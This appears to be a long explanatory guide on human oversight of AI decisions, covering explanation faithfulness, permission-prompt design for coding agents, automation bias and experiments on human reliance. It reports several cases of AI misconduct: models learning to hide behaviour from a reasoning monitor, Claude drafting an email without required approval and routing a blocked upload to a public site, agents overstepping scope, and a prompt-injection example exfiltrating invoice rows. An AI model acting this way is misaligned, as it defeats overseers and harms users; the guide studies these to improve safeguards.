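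The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. One model that had learned to disclose random words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on biased opinions, and the other combinations showed no similar effect. A lender that trains its model to mention colleagues' comments therefore cannot assume that it will also mention postcodes.

Some of the improvement may not be real. The researchers labelled which additions mattered before training began and did not update the labels as the models changed. The models' decisions may therefore have moved closer to the old labels, which would raise the score without improving disclosure. The explanations also became shorter, and the reward gives no credit for useful statements such as "A colleague recommended refusal, but this did not affect the decision."

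Another experiment suggests that disclosure needs its own training. Cheah and colleagues taught the same models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this on familiar kinds of questions, but their ordinary explanations still did not mention the additions.

Training on written reasoning can also backfire. Barez and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who based part of the reward on a monitor that read the models' reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

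### Read the model's internal activity

Hint tests can find only the influences that someone thinks to test, but reading a model's internal activity could reveal others. In one example that involved no hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and was then asked how it did so. It gave a reasonable-sounding answer, that it had added the digits and carried the one, as taught in school. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had also used a shortcut, similar to looking up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60.

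To confirm that a piece of a model's internal activity matters, researchers alter it and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues note that the most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models, while less demanding ones often reveal only correlations. Jia and Mu could predict from Gemma-2-9B's internal activity, with about 75% accuracy, whether it would ignore a planted error, correct it or follow it. But when they altered the activity behind these predictions, they changed the outcome in at most about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. The activity may have been correlated with what the model did without being the main cause.

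Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text would make that activity easier to use. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that this kind of translation is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation can also read well and still be wrong, so it needs its own tests. A lender that uses a language model over the internet usually cannot see the model's internal activity, so it would have to rely on the provider to translate it.

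## Design the approval request

An operator that cannot determine an agent's real reasons can still make the agent wait for a person's approval. The protection this gives depends on what the approver sees, what they know and how many similar requests they have already answered. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### Choose which actions need approval

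Actions most need approval when a fixed rule can neither allow nor forbid them outright. Examples include deleting records, sending files outside the organisation, spending money and changing something that belongs to someone else.

The agent should ask for approval when it is about to go beyond the task, not only when an action is on a list of dangerous ones. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous. When developers had stepped in, the most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky command.

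Gaps in the list matter because, as *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out, approval requests protect users only from the effects they cover. If an agent must ask before emailing a file but not before sharing a folder, it can give an outsider the same file without asking. The software should still request approval when the agent reports that the user wanted the action. But adding requests also has a drawback, because each one may make the user more likely to approve the next. In simulations that assume this effect, fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

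### Prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many people approve the prompts by reflex. The percentages alone can't show this, because most commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they think it's dangerous.

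An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The company paid 1,053 testers, through a research company, to do coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that the check would have allowed. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

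Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, a change it began on 14 August 2026. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison was not randomized, so the people who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

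The decline over a session looks like habituation, the tendency to respond less to something after seeing it many times. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked AI agents' code for public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality, so improvements in the agents' code could also explain the extra approvals and fewer comments.

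Developers' care in other parts of their work does not seem to carry over to permission prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. It was also more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). People who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for usage. Warning approvers about the risks is therefore unlikely to be enough.

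Researchers found much the same with older permission screens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 experiment in which people tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate, and a 2012 study in which few Android users noticed or understood the permissions an app requested. More encouragingly, a 2013 study found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design.

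Some people respond to constant prompts by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Such users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Let software check routine actions

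Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated permission check, which decides for the user whether an action may go ahead. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its own project, and a separate language model checks most other actions. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When the model blocks an action, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside the company, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

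The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in an early test, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

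An independent test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as clearing out old files. The automated checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the check approved the deletion.

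These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so error rates in everyday work are probably lower. The checks also had little chance of judging many of the actions correctly, because 132 of the 143 forbidden ones broke rules the checks had not been given. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to the user and to a particular component. On the same actions, the checks now approved 8–26% of the forbidden ones, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

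The two sets of results are consistent, because Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues' agents gave ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. Software can detect a destructive command just as reliably at the thousandth prompt as at the first, but it cannot determine whose files the user meant. Spending a minute stating the limits at the start may therefore protect people better than approving 50 commands later. However, the researchers took their limits from an answer key, and real users will forget some of theirs.

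A language model used as an automated check is also opaque, so fixed rules, such as the €50 limit on refunds, should come first. The model can then check what the rules don't cover and send doubtful cases to a person.

### Approve the plan or each step

An approver can review the agent's whole plan before it starts, each action as it comes up, or both. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared these arrangements in a study of 248 people, using an agent built on the outdated GPT-3.5. The agent carried out six simulated tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both and some could do neither.

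Editing the plan helped in one task. The user wanted two currency exchanges, but the agent's plan put both in a single step, so the agent made only one. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, but 10–13% of those who could edit it did. In the three tasks where the plan was already perfect, people's edits made it worse on average. For instance, the agent set an alarm correctly for 89–95% of people who left the plan alone, but for 75–82% of those who could change it.

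Step-by-step checks clearly improved the results of only one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The success rate was about 5% without the checks and 22% with them.

Neither kind of involvement made people better at judging when to trust the agent. Among participants who could not edit the three flawed plans, 79% to 97% trusted each one. Taking part in both stages also required more mental effort. Averaged over all six tasks, participants who took part in both stages succeeded 56% of the time and those who took part in neither succeeded 54% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

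A user who approves a plan sees the agent's overall direction, but the plan can't show an itinerary that the agent hasn't found yet. Agents also often depart from their plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in coding sessions. A user who approves single steps sees the real actions but can miss harm that several of them cause together. A sensible compromise is for the user to approve a short plan that includes the limits of the task, and for the agent to ask again only before it takes a serious action or departs from the plan.

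### Who should approve

A user can approve what an agent does with their own money, messages and files, but cannot consent for other people. The user whose agent proposed deleting another person's files could have clicked "yes" with no right to approve the deletion. The software should have sent the request to the files' owner.

Sometimes the person affected by a decision can't be the one who approves it. A loan applicant can't approve her own loan, so a loan officer has to do it. The officer may miss errors that the applicant would notice at once, such as a missed payment recorded twice. The lender can reduce this problem by showing the officer the applicant's corrections to her data beside the agent's reasons.

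*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a case in which such a safeguard was missing. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Officers could have rejected the match, but they accepted it, and he suffered the consequences.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that a suitable approver should meet: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the lender's case, the officer must be able to stop the refusal, have enough information to judge it, be alert enough to do so and want to get it right. An officer whose manager counts the files closed per hour may meet the first two conditions and still approve everything. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs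 of approvals.

### Show the consequence of the action

An approver who sees only a command may not know what it will do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative approval prompts like this in 31 of its 290 reports.

Even a clear description of the next action can leave out what makes it harmful. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their instruction.

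The researchers designed a screen around four principles:

- **Restate what the user wanted.** The screen quotes the words "summary totals only", so the user doesn't have to remember them.
- **Show the exact action.** It names the tool, the file and the recipient as the surrounding software recorded them, not as the agent describes them.
- **State the combined consequence.** It explains that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it.
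- **Let the approver check every claim.** It links this statement to the log entries for selecting the rows and creating the file, and it marks any missing evidence.

These facts come from the event log, so they do not depend on whether the agent's stated reasons are faithful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the approver can undo the action. A request that follows all this advice might read:

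> You asked the agent to send the auditor "summary totals only". Its next step is to email the auditor report.csv, which contains individual invoice rows (log entries 3 and 4). You cannot recall the email after it is sent. Should the agent send it?

Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

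| Screen | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plain log | The exact details, the user's instructions and all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, arranged by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

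Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from arranging it better is uncertain. After adjustment for factors such as the type of task, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

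The statements on the consequence screen were always correct in this study. In real use, software has to work out each consequence, and the researchers' program missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test. An approver who trusts the screen could easily approve a violation the program missed.

### What better decisions cost

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are unsafe. With the conventional prompt, approvers would allow 55% of the unsafe requests, or 5.5. They would also refuse 8.3% of the 990 harmless requests, or about 82. If each decision took the median time of 16.3 seconds, reviewing all 1,000 requests would take about 4.5 hours. The table compares this with other arrangements.

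| | Unsafe actions let through | Harmless actions refused | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 5.5 | 82 | 4.5 hours |
| Plain log | 3.3 | 124 | 10.7 hours |
| Consequence screen | 2.4 | 140 | 9.2 hours |
| Consequence screen for the 100 riskiest requests | 3.2 | 13 | 0.9 hours |

Compared with the conventional prompt, the consequence screen stops about three more unsafe actions, but it also leads to 58 more wrong refusals and takes 4.7 more hours. If an hour costs €40 and a wrong refusal €5, the added cost is about €480. The consequence screen is therefore worth using if an unsafe action does more than about €155 of damage on average. Leaking a supplier's prices could easily cost more than that, but a badly named file would not.

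The last row shows what would happen if software could limit approval requests to 100 actions, including nine of the 10 unsafe ones, and let the other 900 go ahead. This does better than the conventional prompt on all three measures, so choosing what to ask about may matter more than redesigning the screen.

However, these rates may not hold in real work. On average, half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason to read closely. When only one request in 100 is unsafe, people are likely to approve more of everything. In Anthropic's experiment, where the dangerous command came among many ordinary ones, testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt. At Anthropic's rate, 8.6 of the 10 unsafe actions would get through. People would probably also refuse fewer safe requests,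 since Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of all prompts. This comparison is rough because the studies used different people and tasks. Hossain and colleagues call for tests in which unsafe requests are less common.

### What counts as a yes

Active approval means the approver sees a particular action and does something to allow it, when refusing would have been just as easy. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count.

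Products do not always follow this standard. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". When "Needs approval" was selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and later claimed to have inferred permission from the user's request. A draft does little harm, but someone who chooses "Needs approval" expects to make the decision. Michael and Roesner describe a wider pattern in which such settings appear to give users control while reducing the control they actually have.

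Approving one action does not approve the next one like it or, as Anthropic puts it, "one approval isn't a pattern". Some systems nevertheless use past choices to predict what a user will allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness, habit or a deadline, so a system that learns from them could permanently allow actions the user approved without paying attention.

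Users still need a way to avoid answering the same question repeatedly. An "always allow" option is reasonable if it has narrow limits, such as one type of command in one folder until the end of the day, and if the user can withdraw it. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw an existing session's access to a folder, short of uninstalling the app. Of the 21 permission systems from research that they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

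For rare and serious decisions, approvers can record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Green mentions experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice after doing this. A loan officer, for example, could read the documents and note a provisional decision first. A lender could do this for every refused mortgage, but it would be far too slow for every command a coding agent runs.

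### If the action changes after approval

An approval should cover only what the approver saw. Suppose the user approves sending report.csv when it contains only totals, and the agent then rewrites the file before sending it. The file name and recipient haven't changed, but the user has not approved the new contents. The software can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved file, a short code computed from its contents, and checking that the file still matches it immediately before sending. Hossain and colleagues' design also requires a new check if the details of an action change after review.

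If the agent asked for new approval after every small change, the approver would again get too many prompts. The approver can instead allow a range, such as a payment of up to €100 to a named supplier before Friday. If the price rises from €95 to €98, the agent can pay, but at €104 it must ask again.

The same applies to an approved plan. In Wu and colleagues' study, some developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked. Of these, 59% wanted the agent to check with them when it departed from its plan, compared with 34% of the other developers. The new request should show what has changed, so the approver doesn't have to compare two long plans.

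A refusal must also still apply when the agent tries another route. Agents often do this when they are denied permission, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check stopped it. If the user refuses to let the agent email the invoice rows, the software should therefore block that email and record that the rows must not leave by any route.

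The event log should record the request exactly as the approver saw it, who answered it and when, and what the agent did next. If a supplier later complains that the auditor has its prices, the operator can check whether the request showed that the file contained them.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues they have two flaws. The first is that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they override it, they tend to make the decision worse. American judges, for example, have often detained defendants whom a risk assessment recommended for release.

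The second flaw is that a human in the process makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green's example is *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it changes no decisions, and that if it does change them, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply. In Detroit, the police chief blamed a wrongful arrest on sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time.

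Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that a public agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the system without approval. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however good the oversight was.

This evidence may apply less to approval requests, because much of it concerns predictions, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which algorithms may make better than people. Approving an agent's action can be easier because the approver may know something the agent doesn't. For example, only the user knows for certain whether the auditor is allowed to see more than the totals. But this knowledge doesn't help if the user doesn't read the request, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

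Another reply is that oversight fails under bad conditions, which operators can improve. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* offers its four conditions to both critics and supporters of oversight as a guide to when it is useful. The large differences between Hossain and colleagues' screens also suggest that design matters. Green accepts that better design may help but doubts it can fully solve the problem, since training reduces people's tendency to defer to automation without eliminating it. He adds that effective approvers could make it harder to oppose a system that nobody should use.

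European law has begun to recognise the first flaw. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a loan officer who must clear 200 files by evening may know about automation bias but have no time to resist it. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal commentary site, warns more broadly that European rules on human involvement risk creating only the appearance of oversight.

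Green wrote about governments, but a company can apply his test to its own agents. Before relying on approval, the company should have evidence that its approvers refuse bad requests under normal working conditions. If they catch only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the company should remove the agent's ability to take the dangerous action or find another safeguard.

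## Test whether people decide better

An operator can test whether an explanation works by having its intended readers make decisions with and without it, on cases where the operator knows the right answer.

### Plant errors and compare groups

Suppose the lender wants to know whether the agent's reasons help its loan officers. It collects 100 past applications and works out the correct decision on each under its own rules. It makes sure the agent's recommendation is right on 80 and plants an error in the other 20, such as a missed payment counted twice. It divides its officers at random into three groups. One group decides alone, one sees the recommendation, and one sees the recommendation and the reasons.

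The group that sees only the recommendation is necessary because a recommendation can improve decisions by itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The explanation added only 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but without the prediction-only result it would have appeared to add six.

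A test without errors can also mislead. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct. People do best in such a test by accepting everything, so an explanation that only makes them more compliant appears to improve their decisions. The planted errors should be similar in kind to the system's real ones and, if the lender has enough cases, similar in frequency, because people are likely to check less closely when errors are rare.

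The people in the test should also resemble the real readers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices, so the results may not carry over to experienced loan officers. Applicants need a different test because they don't accept or reject recommendations. The lender could give them invented refusal letters and count how many find the incorrect entry or work out what would have changed the decision.

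### Count each kind of mistake

The table gives invented results for the two groups that saw the agent's recommendations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 85% |
| Wrongful rejection | 5% | 1% |

An officer can only approve or refuse, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right decision. Accuracy is the number of right recommendations accepted plus the number of wrong ones rejected, which is 76 + 6 = 82 without explanations and 79 + 3 = 82 with them. Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that officers accept, and wrongful rejection is the share of right ones they reject.

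The explanations led officers to accept six more recommendations, three right and three wrong. Accuracy didn't change, but the lender may still be worse off. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs five times as much as rejecting a right one, the total cost rises from 74 units to 86.

Accuracy also depends on how many errors the tester plants. Suppose officers kept accepting right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before. If the agent were right in 95 cases out of 100, the explanations would raise accuracy from about 92% to 95%. If it were right in only 50, they would lower accuracy from 62.5% to about 57%. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

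Overreliance has a weakness of its own, because it includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI. To separate these, the tester can ask for a decision before showing the recommendation and then see who changes their mind. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, uses two measures of this kind:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people correct after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

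relative self-reliance = right first answers that people keep after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice.

Someone who always knew when to follow an AI's suggestion would correct every wrong first answer when the suggestion was right, and keep every right first answer when the suggestion was wrong. People can fall far short of this. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was right, they corrected 200 of 481 wrong first answers (42%). When it was wrong, they kept 109 of 203 right ones (54%).

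Asking for a first answer may itself make people think harder. If officers won't give one in their real work, the lender should also test a group that sees the recommendation immediately.

The lender should also measure time and confidence separately. An explanation that prevents one mistake in 100 files may not be worth an extra ten minutes per file. Officers should rate how sure they are of each decision, and the lender should compare these ratings for right and wrong decisions, because a rise in average confidence is a bad sign if it comes from officers who have just missed an error.

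Ratings of trust or satisfaction cannot replace any of these measures. Trust is an attitude toward a system, while reliance is what people do with its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Others may trust it mainly because it agrees with them.

### Explanations that made people agree

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have improved their results.

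The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

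On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words reached 88%. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

People's opinions of the AI would have suggested that the explanations helped. For the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI helpful when a person wrote the explanations and included a counterargument whenever the AI was unsure, compared with 57% when they saw only its recommendation and confidence. But the explanations did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

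### Prompts to think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer could make them stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

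The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures and suggested replacements, with reasons. When it picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time. With the prompts, this fell to 48%.

The prompts reduced the problem but did not solve it. When the AI's advice was wrong, people chose the right ingredient 27% of the time with a prompt and 8% without one, but people who had no AI were right on 49% of the same pictures. Over all pictures, accuracy was 57% with the prompts and 56% without them, so people given prompts must also have lost some of the benefit of good advice. The study had no group that saw recommendations without reasons, so it tested the effect of the prompts but not of the explanations.

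People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an operator that chose the most popular design might choose the one with which people catch the fewest errors. The prompts also helped some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, accuracy after wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among other people it rose from 3% to 6%, a change that could be chance.

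### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. On this view, explanations often fail because reading them takes about as much work as doing the task.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it recommended, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

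Highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that size without help takes a long time, but following a coloured line to see whether it hits a wall is much easier. Further studies found that overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, as a highlighted route is compared with a written list such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for being right.

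These explanations contained a visible mistake whenever the answer was wrong, but real ones often don't. A list of the factors behind a credit score has nothing like a line through a wall to reveal an error. If the lender's agent has counted one missed payment twice, "two missed payments" looks the same as it would if there had been two.

### Clinicians and biased models

Professional training does not ensure that people can use an explanation to catch an error. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. Each clinician diagnosed patients from nine short case descriptions. Some cases included predictions from either an ordinary AI model or one the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly selected some clinicians to also see images highlighting what the model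 had used.

According to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. With the biased model's predictions, it was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and adding explanations did not undo the drop.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations revealed the bias by showing that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician had to notice such a feature, recognise that it was irrelevant and then find the right diagnosis without the AI's help. Unlike a route through a wall, a diagnosis based on a bad reason can still be right.

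### Check the work of a web-using agent

An agent's work takes longer to check than a single prediction, because an error can occur at any step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that searches the web and records its steps in text and screenshots.

The first study showed how easily people miss a small error. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

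In the second study, people judged an agent's finished work using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' comments are more informative than these percentages. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

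The researchers then built a display that linked a checklist of this kind to the agent's full record. In the third study, each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
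| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

An effect size is a difference divided by the usual variation between results. People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new display, and their times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so the effect size is 41/62, or 0.66. A correction for small samples reduces this to 0.65, which is written as −0.65 because people took less time. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

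The interval for time, which covers the effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a very large saving to a slight delay. The study therefore suggests that the display is faster but does not establish it. Across all answers, including wrong ones and those where there was no error to find, the saving was only 12 seconds (effect size −0.29).

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so overreliance didn't change. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary record.

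The rise in confidence is the most worrying result, though its interval nearly reaches zero. It is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and some of these came from the same people. The green ticks on the checklist may be one cause. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a tick beside that requirement.

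A test with 12 people is enough to reveal that a display is confusing or that users overlook a guessed price, but it is too small to measure a modest benefit. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two separate groups takes about 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. For an effect of 0.18, that is about 500 people per group. Having each person use both displays reduces the number needed, but 12 would still be far too few.

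### What the reviews find

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (effect size −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro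 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review that AI agents update automatically. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The overall pattern is similar, with people working with AI doing better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). But this time, studies in which the AI gave an explanation found larger gains over people alone.

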